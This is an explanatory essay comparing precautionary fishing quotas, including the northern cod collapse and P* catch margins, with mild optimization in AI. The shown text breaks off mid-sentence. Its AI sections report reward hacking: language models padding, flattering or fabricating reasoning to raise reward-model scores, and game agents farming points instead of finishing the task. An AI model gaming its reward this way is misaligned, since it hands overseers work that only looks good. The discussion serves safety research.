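# Holding back optimization: what precautionary fishing quotas can teach about mild optimization in AI

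## What is being held back in a fishery, and what in an AI system?

A precautionary fishing quota is a catch limit that managers set below the largest catch they believe a fish stock can sustain. Managers adopted this practice over several decades because the estimates behind their quotas were often wrong. Mild optimization, a similar-sounding idea from AI safety research, covers any design in which an AI agent pursues its objective without maximizing it. The researchers who propose it worry that the objective is usually a rough stand-in for what people want, and that a capable system pursuing it hard can produce results nobody intended.

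Fishery managers hold back fishing, and designers of mild optimizers hold back search, the effort a system puts into finding the option with the highest score. Both kinds of restraint can mean giving up some benefit. Judging whether the restraint is worthwhile requires a model of what happens as effort increases, and fisheries science has had a simple one since the 1950s.

### Surplus growth and the largest lasting catch

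A fish stock that nobody fishes does not grow for ever. Food and space run short, and the stock settles at a ceiling, its carrying capacity K. The Schaefer model describes growth below that ceiling in one line. If B is the biomass, the total weight of fish in the stock, then each year the stock adds

rB(1 − B/K)

tonnes, where r is the growth rate of a stock so small that crowding does not slow it. A tiny stock adds little because it has few fish to breed. A stock close to K also adds little, because crowding cancels most of the growth. The yearly gain peaks halfway, at B = K/2. Fisheries scientists call this gain surplus growth, since a fleet can take exactly that much each year and leave the stock where it was. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) credits Schaefer and, independently, the economist Gordon with showing in 1954 that the largest lasting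 catch comes from holding a stock at the size where it grows fastest.

Now add a fleet. The fishing rate F is roughly the share of the stock that the fleet takes per year, so the catch is F times B. Over the long run the stock settles where growth equals catch:

rB(1 − B/K) = FB

Dividing by B and rearranging gives a stock of K(1 − F/r). Multiplying that by F gives the long-run catch:

FK(1 − F/r)

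This is a symmetrical hump when plotted against F. The catch is zero when nobody fishes and zero again when F reaches r, because at that rate the fleet removes fish as fast as even an uncrowded stock can replace them. The catch peaks at rK/4, when F = r/2. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, or MSY, and the rate that produces it is F-MSY.

Take a stock with r = 0.4 per year and K = 1,000 tonnes.

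| Fishing rate F | Long-run stock (tonnes) | Long-run catch (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 750 | 75 |
| 0.16 | 600 | 96 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The best rate is 0.2, which holds the stock at 500 tonnes and yields 100 tonnes a year. The curve is flat near its top, so a fleet that fishes a fifth less hard, at 0.16, catches only 4 tonnes less a year and leaves another 100 tonnes of fish in the water. The table also shows that a steady catch of 75 tonnes can come from a healthy stock of 750 tonnes or a depleted one of 250, so a manager who looked only at the landings could not tell which.

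According to QuantEcon's economics lecture *Fishery Management*, fishery managers around the world adopted maximum sustainable yield (MSY) after the Second World War and used it to set quotas and restrictions. Much international fisheries law is still based on it.

### What a stock assessment estimates, and why it errs

Fishing at F-MSY requires knowing r, K and B. Nobody can count the fish, so managers rely on a stock assessment, a statistical model that estimates how many fish there are and how hard the fleet is fishing them. Analysts give the model past catches and biological information such as growth rates and age at maturity. The National Research Council's *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (1998) explains that an assessment also estimates recruitment, the number of young fish joining the stock, and projects how different catches would affect the stock.

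Error can enter a stock assessment in many places. Natural mortality, the rate at which fish die of causes other than fishing, is poorly known for most stocks, so analysts have to use an estimate. Catch per day at sea can mislead as an index of abundance, because better gear can raise it while the fish decline. A complex assessment can have more than 40 parameters and settings, and uncertainty accumulates with each one that analysts must estimate. No one directly observes the true biomass, so analysts can't check their results against it.

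Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, got around this by comparing older and newer assessments of 230 stocks. They checked each older assessment's estimate for its final year against the newest assessment's estimate for the same year, which had the benefit of hindsight. The estimated biomass for a given year changed by an average factor of 1.40 between assessments. The older assessments were too optimistic for 66% of the stocks, and across all stocks they overstated biomass, relative to its historical peak, by an average of 11.5%. In 8.5% of the older assessments, the figure was more than double the later one.

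Past estimates are judged here against the newest assessment, which is itself a model. Edgar and colleagues reasonably argue that this assessment should be the most accurate on average because it uses the longest run of data, though it could still be wrong. They also found that the errors were uneven. As Froese and Pauly (2024) summarize in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, past estimates were roughly right for sustainably fished stocks and much too high for overfished ones. Some of that difference may come from how stocks are classified. The newest assessment is used both to decide which stocks count as overfished and to judge the older estimates. If a stock's newest estimate happens to be too low, the stock can be classed as overfished and its older estimates will look too high. Edgar and colleagues got much the same result when they classified stocks by their state five years earlier,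 which weakens this concern but doesn't remove it.

In the worked example, overestimating the stock has the same effect as fishing harder. Suppose a manager sets each year's quota at 0.2 of the estimated stock. If the estimate is always 10% too high, the true fishing rate is 0.22 and the long-run catch is 99 tonnes, a loss too small to notice. If it is always 40% too high, the rate is 0.28, the stock falls to 300 tonnes and the catch to 84. If it is always double the true stock, the rate is 0.4 and the stock eventually falls to zero. The example is harsher than most fisheries, because real errors shift from year to year and managers reassess, but it shows that the damage grows much faster than the error.

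Mistakes about r do harm too. If the true value is 0.3 and the manager believes 0.4, fishing at 0.2 yields about 67 tonnes a year from a stock that could give 75. Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, give this sensitivity as one reason managers often set fishing at a fixed fraction of the estimated best rate, such as 80%. Managers write that fraction into a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that turns the estimated state of a stock into a catch limit.

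### Proxies, and what pushing on them does

For AI, the problem starts with a gap between the true objective, which is what people want, and the proxy, which is the measurable score that someone optimizes in its place. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department whose heads want good research but count publications because good research is hard to measure. At first the count and the research improve together. Then time runs short, and staff start publishing many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

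This is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours options that score higher on its measure. A department applies a little pressure if it mentions publication counts at the annual review, and a lot if it decides every promotion by the count. In the second case, it can expect more of those near-identical papers.

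Neth also works through a numerical example, using a model by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A world's true value is the sum of its happiness x and its beauty y, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, for a total of 6. Some resources are still unused, so x can rise to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to nearly 6.6. Beyond that, more happiness means less beauty. At x = 4, beauty has dropped to 2 and the total is back to 6. The proxy reaches its maximum at about x = 4.25, where beauty is zero and the total is also about 4.25.

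Whether maximizing the proxy helps or hurts depends on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, a total of 4, the same maximization also ends at 4.25, a slight improvement. Maximizing a proxy is worse than doing nothing only when there is enough of the unmeasured good to lose. Neth thinks there usually is, and that seems right for most things people care about.

AI developers cannot simply avoid proxies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom level and carrying it back out. Wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so developers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises with every monster killed. Many high-scoring agents in the contest stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

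Language models show the same problem. Developers often train them against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would rate highly. Past a certain point, the predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, a pattern that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls reward over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, flattery and fabricated reasoning among the ways models raise the predicted rating without giving better answers. Researchers roughly gauge optimization pressure by how far training has moved a model from where it started.

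Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why optimizing an imperfect proxy harder can do harm, not merely stop helping. Any proxy overstates the value of some options, and a stronger search is more likely to select them. The top scorer among ten options is probably just a good one, but the top scorer among ten million is much more likely to be one that the proxy badly overrates, because the search has had far more chances to find such an option.

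Mild optimization is an attempt to limit that selection. A quantilizer, for example, samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions, and a satisficer accepts any option that meets a set standard. Other designs keep a trained system close to a trusted reference. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means pushing on a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. Someone has to notice that things are getting worse, which Neth concedes is hard when harm arrives late or has several causes. A participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects more generally that a mild method only weakens the bias towards overrated options, so enough pressure could still carry a system far off course.

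### The same decision, with the error in different places

A fisheries manager and an AI designer both have to choose how strongly to optimize using an estimate that may be wrong. The manager sets the fishing mortality rate, F, while the designer might set the number of candidate answers a system searches through or how long training runs. If F is too low, the fishery forgoes catch that the stock would have replaced, and if it is too high, fishing can ruin the stock. Optimizing an AI system too little forgoes useful work it could have done, while optimizing too much can produce a result that scores well but that nobody wanted.

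The error tends to be different in fisheries and AI systems, though. Managers who aim for a large, lasting catch mostly do want one. They misjudge how many fish are in the sea and how fast they breed, and better surveys reduce that error. In an AI system, the objective itself may be wrong. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2016 experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the agent's reward was the in-game score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It went the wrong way round the track, caught fire repeatedly, and scored on average 20% higher than human players. The agent had made no mistake about how the game worked, and more accurate knowledge of the game would only have made it better at circling the lagoon.

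This is a difference of degree. Fisheries also have trouble with their objective. *Fish should not be in isolation* (2020) reviews complaints that MSY, which managers usually calculate one species at a time, has led to degraded ecosystems and overfishing. AI systems, in turn, make ordinary estimation errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that such errors would pull a system away from its intended objective even if developers could specify it perfectly, which in practice they cannot.

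The comparison is therefore an analogy that needs testing, since two humped curves can look alike for unrelated reasons. The Schaefer curve turns down because fishing depletes the stock, and two parameters determine where the downturn begins. Nobody has a similar formula for where the curve turns down for an arbitrary proxy.

No earlier work seems to compare harvest rules with mild optimizers, but several sources come close. Orange Pill Wiki's *The North Atlantic Cod Collapse*, an undated entry of unclear authorship, draws the most explicit lesson, treating the collapse as a warning to AI governance against managing complex systems by optimization. It recommends resilience, which is a broader idea than stopping short of a maximum. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) had language models share a simulated fishery, a pasture and a polluted environment. No model of that generation sustained the resource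 in every run, and the smaller ones never sustained it past the first month. Pihlakas (2025) also tests language models on sustaining a renewable resource, to see whether they behave like runaway optimizers.

Fisheries modellers have also let an AI agent set the quota. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) reports that an agent rewarded for its harvest did as well as the mathematically optimal policy, and warns that such agents may earn their reward in unexpected ways. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) use the same example in *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* to ask who gets to define the reward.

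Montealegre-Mora and colleagues then ran harder simulations, with three interacting species and two fisheries. Their agent landed more fish and caused fewer near-extinctions than both standard families of harvest rule. But it had two advantages that real managers lack, because it was given the exact size of every stock and the simulated fleet took exactly the catch it set. The result is therefore a weaker argument for optimizing harder with a richer model than it first appears.

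## Why did fisheries managers stop aiming for the largest catch?

In 1850 most people with an opinion on the matter thought that sea fish could not run out. According to Nielsen's *The Evolution of Fisheries Management Philosophy*, that belief ended around 1900, by which time growing demand and better gear had depleted the most valuable stocks. People looking for a simple remedy then became interested in catching the greatest possible weight of fish. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) date the first formulation of maximum sustainable yield (MSY) to the 1930s and its heyday to the 1950s, the decade of Schaefer's model. Diplomats had adopted the aim by 1949, when the convention that created a commission for the Northwest Atlantic fisheries gave its purpose as maintaining a "maximum sustained catch".

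Peter Larkin, a Canadian fisheries scientist, made the best-known attack on MSY in a 1977 article that he called an epitaph for it. Larkin thought the target was risky because a stock is often a mixture of smaller populations that breed at different rates, and a fishing rate that suits the average is too high for the slow ones. Suppose the 1,000-tonne stock in the earlier example is two populations, each with a carrying capacity of 500 tonnes, one with r = 0.6 and the other with r = 0.2. The average is still 0.4, so the manager fishes both at 0.2 and expects 100 tonnes a year. The slow population dies out, and the fast one yields 67 tonnes a year. Fishing both at 0.15 would have kept both alive and yielded 75 tonnes.

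Heavy fishing also removes the older fish, which leaves the stock dependent on a few young age groups and vulnerable to a run of bad breeding years. Larkin added that nobody can maximize the catch of every species at once when some eat others, and that the largest catch is rarely the most profitable.

### F0.1, a deliberately cautious rate

A more careful rule was already in use when Larkin wrote. In *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* (1973), Gulland and Boerema argued that sustainable yield is not an adequate guide when the biology is complicated, and proposed several alternatives, including the catch that corresponds to a desired fishing rate. The National Research Council cites their paper for F0.1, the rate that many managers later chose.

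The rule starts from yield per recruit, the total weight that a fleet takes from one year's batch of young fish over the whole life of the batch, divided by the number of fish in it. Plotted against the fishing rate, yield per recruit climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because a fleet that fishes hard catches many fish before they have grown. If the curve has a peak, the rate at the peak is Fmax. F0.1 is the rate at which the slope of the curve has fallen to one tenth of its slope at zero fishing. Writing Y(F) for yield per recruit and Y′ for its slope:

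Y′(F0.1) = 0.1 × Y′(0)

If the first boat on an unfished stock adds 100 tonnes to the yield, the fleet should stop growing when one more boat would add only 10 tonnes.

The National Research Council concedes that the definition is arbitrary, and there is no biological reason to choose a tenth. It is useful because F0.1 is lower than Fmax and saves a good deal of fishing effort with little loss of yield. In the earlier Schaefer example, the same slope test gives a fishing rate of 0.18, compared with 0.2 for F-MSY. The catch drops from 100 tonnes to 99, and the stock rises from 500 tonnes to 550. Real stocks can gain more. Across 91 well-studied stocks, fishing at Fmax left on average 21% of the spawning fish per recruit that an unfished stock would have, while fishing at F0.1 left 38%.

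But the yield-per-recruit calculation takes the number of young fish as given, so it cannot show whether the fleet has left too few adults to produce them. F0.1 is also a fishing rate, so a quota in tonnes based on it depends on an estimate of the stock. Butterworth and Punt, in *The Role of Harvest Control Laws, Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the traditional procedure, in which scientists put one "best" assessment into a harvest control rule based on a rate such as F0.1, and nobody tests what happens if that assessment is wrong.

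### Northern cod, 1977 to 1992

The northern cod of southern Labrador and Newfoundland's northern Grand Bank once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers were taking most of the fish, and the stock shrank through the 1970s. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles, took control of most of the fishery and adopted F0.1 as its target, which for this stock was a fishing mortality rate of about 0.2.

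Treating F as the share of the stock caught per year works well enough at low rates, but F is really a continuous rate and can exceed 1. If natural deaths run at 0.2 a year, the share of the fish that the fleet catches in a year is

F/(F + 0.2) × (1 − e^−(F + 0.2))

which comes to 16% at the intended rate of 0.2. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, later reconstructed what the fleet had actually done. For the older cod, they put F above 1 in both 1989 and 1990. At F = 1 the formula gives 58%. Managers had meant to take about one large cod in six each year, and the fleet was taking more than half.

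The stock estimates explain much of this. Scientists tracked the cod mainly through an annual autumn survey, in which research vessels trawled the whole area, and through the catch rates of commercial trawlers. During the 1980s the catch rates pointed to a faster recovery than the survey did, and the assessments drew on both. Meanwhile, inshore fishermen, who set traps and nets near the coast, were complaining that their catches had dropped.

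Better gear can keep a commercial catch rate high while a stock declines, and so can skippers' habit of going where the fish are. If the stock halves but the remaining cod crowd together so that an hour's trawling takes twice the share of them, the catch per hour does not change. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* found a pattern of this kind in the survey records, where very dense hauls, of more than 500 kg, held steady at about 1.5% of all hauls until 1992 and then disappeared. The study attributes the steady share to cod continuing to form a small, constant number of dense schools, which drew in fish from surrounding waters where cod were becoming scarcer.

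It is less certain how much this misled the assessments. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, points out that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the cod collapse against the data, and examines this one. Surveys can also be misleading. Myers and Cadigan found that when a survey overestimated the number of three-year-old fish in a given year, it usually overestimated the four-year-olds too, perhaps because the net had fished unusually well that season. Assessments that treated these errors as independent had much less information than they appeared to.

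In spring 1987, government scientists calculated that fishing at F0.1 would yield 266,000 tonnes in 1988, and that figure became the quota, according to *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* by Baird, Bishop and Murphy. By the autumn 1988 assessment, it was apparent that the scientists had overestimated the stock, and the F0.1 catch for 1989 was estimated at about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous figure.

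The fisheries minister, facing the closure of fish plants across Newfoundland, set the 1989 quota at 235,000 tonnes. The quota was still about 190,000 tonnes in 1991. Between 1991 and 1992, the estimate of the harvestable stock fell by 500,000 tonnes, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery, announcing a two-year moratorium. About 30,000 people lost their jobs in what *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) calls the largest layoff in Canadian history.

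A cautious fishing rate gives little protection against an error of this kind. Under the catch formula, a quota meant to produce F = 0.2 produces about 0.45 if the estimate is double the true stock, and about 1 if it is three and a half times the true stock. The margin built into F0.1 is small compared with either increase. Not all of the overrun came from bad estimates, since ministers overrode the advice after 1988 and fleets landed or dumped fish that they did not report. But the two problems are connected, because years of optimistic forecasts had encouraged companies to build boats and plants for a large fishery, and those investments made the later cuts much harder to accept.

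### Fishing or the environment

After the unusually cold winter of 1991, surveys found far fewer cod than the models had predicted. Many government scientists at first attributed the gap to a sudden rise in natural deaths caused by the cold water.

Myers and Cadigan tested that idea by fitting the population model with and without an extra burst of natural mortality in 1991. When they assumed that survey errors were independent, as most assessments did, the burst looked large and statistically significant. But that fit also implied a 1991 population three times that of the mid-1980s, which they considered completely unrealistic. When they allowed errors within the same year to be correlated, the model fitted far better and the burst was no longer significant. In this analysis, the decline had begun around 1985, and fishing alone was heavy enough to cause a collapse. They also cite Hutchings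 and Myers, who showed that 1991 was not unusually cold compared with 1800 to 1950, when the same waters supported catches of 200,000 tonnes a year. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* goes further and concludes that excessive fishing was the only significant cause.

When Myers and Cadigan added the 1993 survey, they did find a significant rise in natural mortality from 1991 onwards. They distrusted this result because the 1993 catch data were poor and the model's estimates were still systematically off, too high for one run of years and too low for the next.

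The environmental explanation has since gained support. The population of capelin, a small fish that cod depend on for food, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) links changes in the cod's natural mortality to the supply of capelin, with the largest predicted spike in 1992. The department now estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, a rate at which about nine in ten cod would die within a year.

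Part of the evidence for that peak in natural mortality used to be circular. Regular, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, explain that the previous model took as an input a baseline natural mortality above 2 for most ages from 1991 to 1994. The current model starts from a constant baseline and still finds a peak, which is better evidence. But models of this type can only divide deaths into those caused by fishing and all others. The earlier version allowed true catches before the moratorium to be at most 1.5 times those reported. If fleets killed more than that, the model would count the excess as natural deaths, and the department accepts that some of the "natural" deaths may have been unreported catch.

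It seems most likely that fishing far above the intended rate had left few old cod, and that the food supply then failed. For a manager in 1988, the distinction between these causes matters less than it might seem, because the F0.1 calculation assumed both constant natural mortality and an accurate stock estimate. A rate chosen on those assumptions gave no protection when either was wrong.

### The reopened fishery and the new limit

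The moratorium was planned for two years but lasted 32. The stock reached its lowest point in 1995, grew mostly between 2010 and 2016, and then stalled. The standard for judging its health then changed. Canada sorts stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. The critical zone lies below a limit reference point, the size under which a stock suffers serious harm. Since 2010 the limit for northern cod had been the average spawning stock of the 1980s. In October 2023 a scientific review replaced it with 40% of B-MSY, the stock size that would produce MSY.

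The 2021 stock was 0.52 times the old limit, deep in the critical zone, but 1.16 times the new one. The department stated that the improvement came from the lower limit and not from more cod. The estimate of the stock had fallen slightly, from 411,000 tonnes to 368,000. Before the decision on reopening, a briefing from Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) described a moderately high risk of decline over three years even with no fishing. The government still reopened the commercial fishery that summer, with authorized removals of 21,317 tonnes from all sources.

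The change was reasonable. Scientists had extended the model back to 1954, which let them estimate how many young a given number of adults produces, and a limit based on that relationship has a firmer basis than one based on the average of a single decade. But B-MSY is also an estimate, and it changes. Dividing the size of the stock by its published ratio to the limit gives an implied limit of about 790,000 tonnes under the old definition, 317,000 in the 2023 review and 238,000 in the latest assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026).

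That assessment puts the 2026 spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, 2.3 times the limit. The healthy zone begins at twice the limit, and the stock has a 70% chance of being in it. With the 2023 limit, the healthy zone would have begun at about 634,000 tonnes, and the stock would have been in the cautious zone. The comparison is rough because the model's estimates of past stock size changed too. According to the assessment, the stock's apparent status has improved more than its biomass has. *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, a critics' briefing, points out that the stock would still be in the critical zone under the older limit.

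In June 2026, the Government of Canada raised the commercial quota for northern cod from 38,000 tonnes to 59,000 (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, remains worried about the stock's long-term sustainability. The federal fisheries department's projections give a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if total removals are about 64,000 tonnes a year, compared with 21% if there is no fishing.

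The data sources also conflict again. Catches have risen, but fishermen have not returned more tags from marked cod, so the tags imply a lower fishing rate than the surveys and catch records do. The scientists dropped the tag data from 2020 onwards to stabilize the model, and they do not yet know why the returns are low.

This case differs from 1988 in its fishing rate. A catch of 59,000 tonnes would be about 11% of the estimated spawning stock. If the true stock were only half the estimate, the share would be 22%. Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist whom Forward interviewed, says the recognized standard for sustainable fishing is about 20%. Canada could overestimate the stock by a factor of two this time and still not repeat the late 1980s, provided natural mortality stays low.

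### From target to legal limit

Northern cod collapsed just as governments were negotiating new rules for the high seas. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that straddle national boundaries or migrate long distances. It requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate, and it forbids them to postpone conservation measures because information is lacking. Its second annex asks for two reference points for each stock, a target to aim for and a limit to avoid. The risk of passing the limit must be very low, and fishing must not exceed the target on average. The annex makes F-MSY, the fishing rate that managers had aimed at for decades, the minimum standard for the limit rather than a target.

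A gap between the two points is essential. The National Research Council observed in 1998 that for many depleted US stocks, the overfishing threshold had in practice become the target, leaving no margin for an overestimate or a bad year.

In the same period, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) drew up voluntary guidelines for all capture fisheries. Under the guidelines, managers should identify undesirable outcomes in advance, along with measures that will avoid or correct them promptly. Where the effect of fishing is uncertain, managers should give priority to conserving the stock's productive capacity. The guidelines also cover fleet size, which governments should keep in line with what stocks can sustain. Newfoundland had already suffered heavy losses from having too large a fleet.

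The 1976 US fisheries law, now known as the Magnuson-Stevens Act, told managers to seek an "optimum yield", meaning the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as "modified" by economic, social or ecological factors. This allowed managers to set the optimum yield above MSY. In 1996, Congress changed "modified" to "reduced", so the optimum yield could no longer exceed MSY. The 2006 reauthorization required annual catch limits low enough to prevent overfishing, and accountability measures for fleets that exceed them. The limits had to be in place by 2010 for stocks already subject to overfishing and by 2011 for most others.

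The 2006 act also bars the regional councils that manage US fisheries from setting a catch limit above the level their scientific committees recommend. A council could not legally do what Canada's minister did in 1989, when he set a quota at nearly double the scientific advice. The act left regulators and scientists to work out formulas for the size of the safety margin.

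## How does a precautionary rule turn uncertainty into a smaller catch?

The quota for sablefish off the US west coast starts as an estimate and shrinks in stages. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) gives draft figures for each stage. Scientists estimate the sablefish stock available to the fleet in 2027 and apply F-MSY, the fishing rate expected to produce the largest sustainable catch. This gives an overfishing limit of 14,935 tonnes, and any larger catch would legally count as overfishing. Because the limit is an estimate, they then subtract 6.5% for scientific uncertainty, which leaves 13,964 tonnes.

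The council can set the catch lower still for economic, ecological or practical reasons. For Pacific cod, the limit is 3,200 tonnes, the scientific margin reduces it to 1,926, and the council's own catch limit is 1,600. Across the council's stocks, the scientific margin for 2027 ranges from 6.5% to about 40%. Many rules also lower the fishing rate itself when a stock becomes small.

The limit can change by far more than the margin. The sablefish limit for 2025 was 39,085 tonnes, and the 2027 limit is 62% lower. Even with the margin subtracted, the allowed catch for 2025 was 36,545 tonnes, nearly two and a half times the 2027 limit. Some of that drop may be a real decline in the stock between those years. But if much of it corrects an earlier overestimate, the 6.5% margin gave little protection.

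### The formula behind the margin

The size of the margin depends on P*, the accepted probability that the allowed catch exceeds the true overfishing limit. Suppose an assessment estimates the limit at L tonnes. Scientists assume that the true limit follows a lognormal distribution with median L, so its logarithm follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ (sigma). This distribution is symmetric in ratios, so the true limit is as likely to be below half the estimate as above double it.

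The manager wants a catch C that has only a probability P* of exceeding the true limit. On the log scale, C has to sit far enough below L that a share P* of the bell curve lies beneath it. The normal quantile z gives that distance in standard deviations, and it is negative whenever P* is below 0.5. So

(ln C − ln L)/σ = z

and therefore

C = L × exp(σz)

For P* = 0.40, z is −0.253. If σ is 0.36, the multiplier is exp(−0.091), or 0.913, and the cut is 9%. Some councils state uncertainty as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a lognormal distribution, σ is the square root of ln(1 + CV²). A CV of 1.0 therefore gives a σ of 0.83, and the cut at P* = 0.40 is 19%.

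| σ | Cut at P* = 0.45 | Cut at P* = 0.40 | Cut at P* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 12% | 34% |
| 0.72 | 9% | 17% | 45% |
| 0.83 (CV of 1.0) | 10% | 19% | 50% |
| 1.44 | 17% | 31% | 70% |

At P* = 0.5, z is zero and the margin disappears, however uncertain the assessment is. US rules forbid councils to set P* above 0.5. The Pacific council's ceiling is 0.45, the North Pacific council allows up to 0.49, and several others choose 0.40 or lower. In a joint paper, staff of the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) discuss raising the Pacific ceiling to 0.499 to let fleets catch more fish. With σ at 0.5, that would shrink the smallest permitted margin from 6% to about 0.1%.

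A council's scientific committee sets σ because the size of the error is a technical question. How much risk to accept is a political question, so the council itself chooses P*.

P* limits how often the allowed catch is too high, but it doesn't limit the size of the excess. When σ is 0.36 and P* is 0.40, the chance that the allowed catch is more than double the true limit is about 1.5%. When σ is 0.83 and P* is the same, the formula cuts the catch more, but that chance still rises to about 14%. So a council that uses the same P* for all its stocks accepts a greater risk of serious overfishing for the stocks it knows least about. Some councils choose a lower P* for those stocks, which offsets part of the added risk.

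### How large is sigma?

A stock assessment's standard error for its own biomass estimate is a sound source for σ only if the model is right. In *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) instead measured how much the biomass estimates from successive assessments of the same stock differed. Between one assessment and the next, scientists had often changed the model, its fixed values, the data or the software, and different people had reviewed the result.

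The study covered 81 assessments of 17 west coast species. For each species and year, Ralston and colleagues averaged the logarithms of all the biomass estimates and measured how far each assessment was from that average. They then pooled the deviations, because most species in the region had no assessment and few had enough assessments for a separate estimate. The pooled standard deviation was 0.36, equivalent to a CV of 37%. The error estimated within the latest assessments averaged 18%, about half as much.

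Pacific whiting is one of the best-studied fish on that coast, and scientists had assessed it 15 times in 18 years. Their estimates of its spawning stock in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The latest assessment of shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, gave an error of only 9%, the joint lowest of the 17, yet its three assessments disagreed more than those of any other species, with a σ of 0.92. Most of that disagreement arose because new information about which sizes of fish the gear tends to catch changed the assumptions behind the calculation. The 9% measured the calculation's precision under one set of assumptions, so it didn't account for such changes.

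Ralston and colleagues call their 37% a lower bound. It includes error in the current biomass but not forecasting errors or the effects of climate, and its calculation assumes that F-MSY is known exactly. Successive assessments also reuse much of the same data, so this method will not detect a mistake that all of them share.

The Pacific council adopted 0.36 for stocks with rich data, twice that for stocks with moderate data and four times that for stocks with poor data. The doubling was a judgement, because the scientists agreed that uncertainty could not fall as data got poorer but had not measured how much it rose. P* was 0.45 for the best-studied stocks and usually 0.40 for the rest. The first margins, for 2011, were therefore 4% for stocks with rich data and 17% for stocks with moderate data.

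Later work led to a higher σ. In *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing*, Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019) measured how much estimates of the overfishing limit itself, which also depends on the fishing rate and the ages of the fish, vary between assessments. They projected the limit forward from each of 18 assessments of seven stocks and got a σ of 0.44 to 0.56, depending on the length of the projection and how they treated the arrival of young fish. The council had already used this research, before it was published, to raise its own values in March 2019. The council also made σ increase as an assessment ages, which is why the sablefish margin rises from 6.5% for 2027 to 7.0% for 2028.

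On the east coast, scientists advising the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) chose a much larger default CV, 100%. They used simulation studies, in which the true size of the stock is known. The typical error was 47% for biomass and 45% for F-MSY, and the two errors had a correlation of about 0.6, so an assessment that overestimated the stock tended to overestimate the safe rate too. Combined on a log scale, those figures give a CV of about 92%, close to the 100% that the scientists adopted. They noted that simulations usually leave out complications that real assessments face, so the real errors may be larger.

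If both councils chose P* = 0.40 for the same estimate, the original Pacific value for uncertainty would cut the catch by 9% and the Mid-Atlantic default by 19%. Both councils would put the risk of overfishing at 40%, and at least one would be wrong. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's scientists accept that if the assumed distribution is inaccurate, P* is no longer the probability of overfishing and is just an ad hoc way of choosing a margin.

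A biased estimate can also make the cut too small. Edgar and colleagues found that older biomass estimates were 11.5% too high on average. If an overfishing limit is too high by the same amount, a 9% cut still leaves the catch above the true limit. With σ at 0.36, the chance of overfishing would be about 52%, rather than the 40% the council had accepted.

Some managers of marine mammals use lower percentiles. As Ralston and colleagues explain, the International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales calculates a distribution of possible catch limits and sets the limit close to the 40th percentile. In the US, managers have to act once people kill more than a set number of marine mammals, and they calculate that number starting from the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate. When σ is 0.36, the 20th percentile is 26% below the median, about three times the cut at the 40th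 percentile.

### Fixed catches and fixed rates

A margin's effect also depends on what managers hold fixed. Take the earlier stock again, with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 tonnes, whose maximum sustainable yield is 100 tonnes a year. A manager could leave a 10% margin by allowing exactly 90 tonnes every year. On the Schaefer curve, growth matches that catch at two stock sizes:

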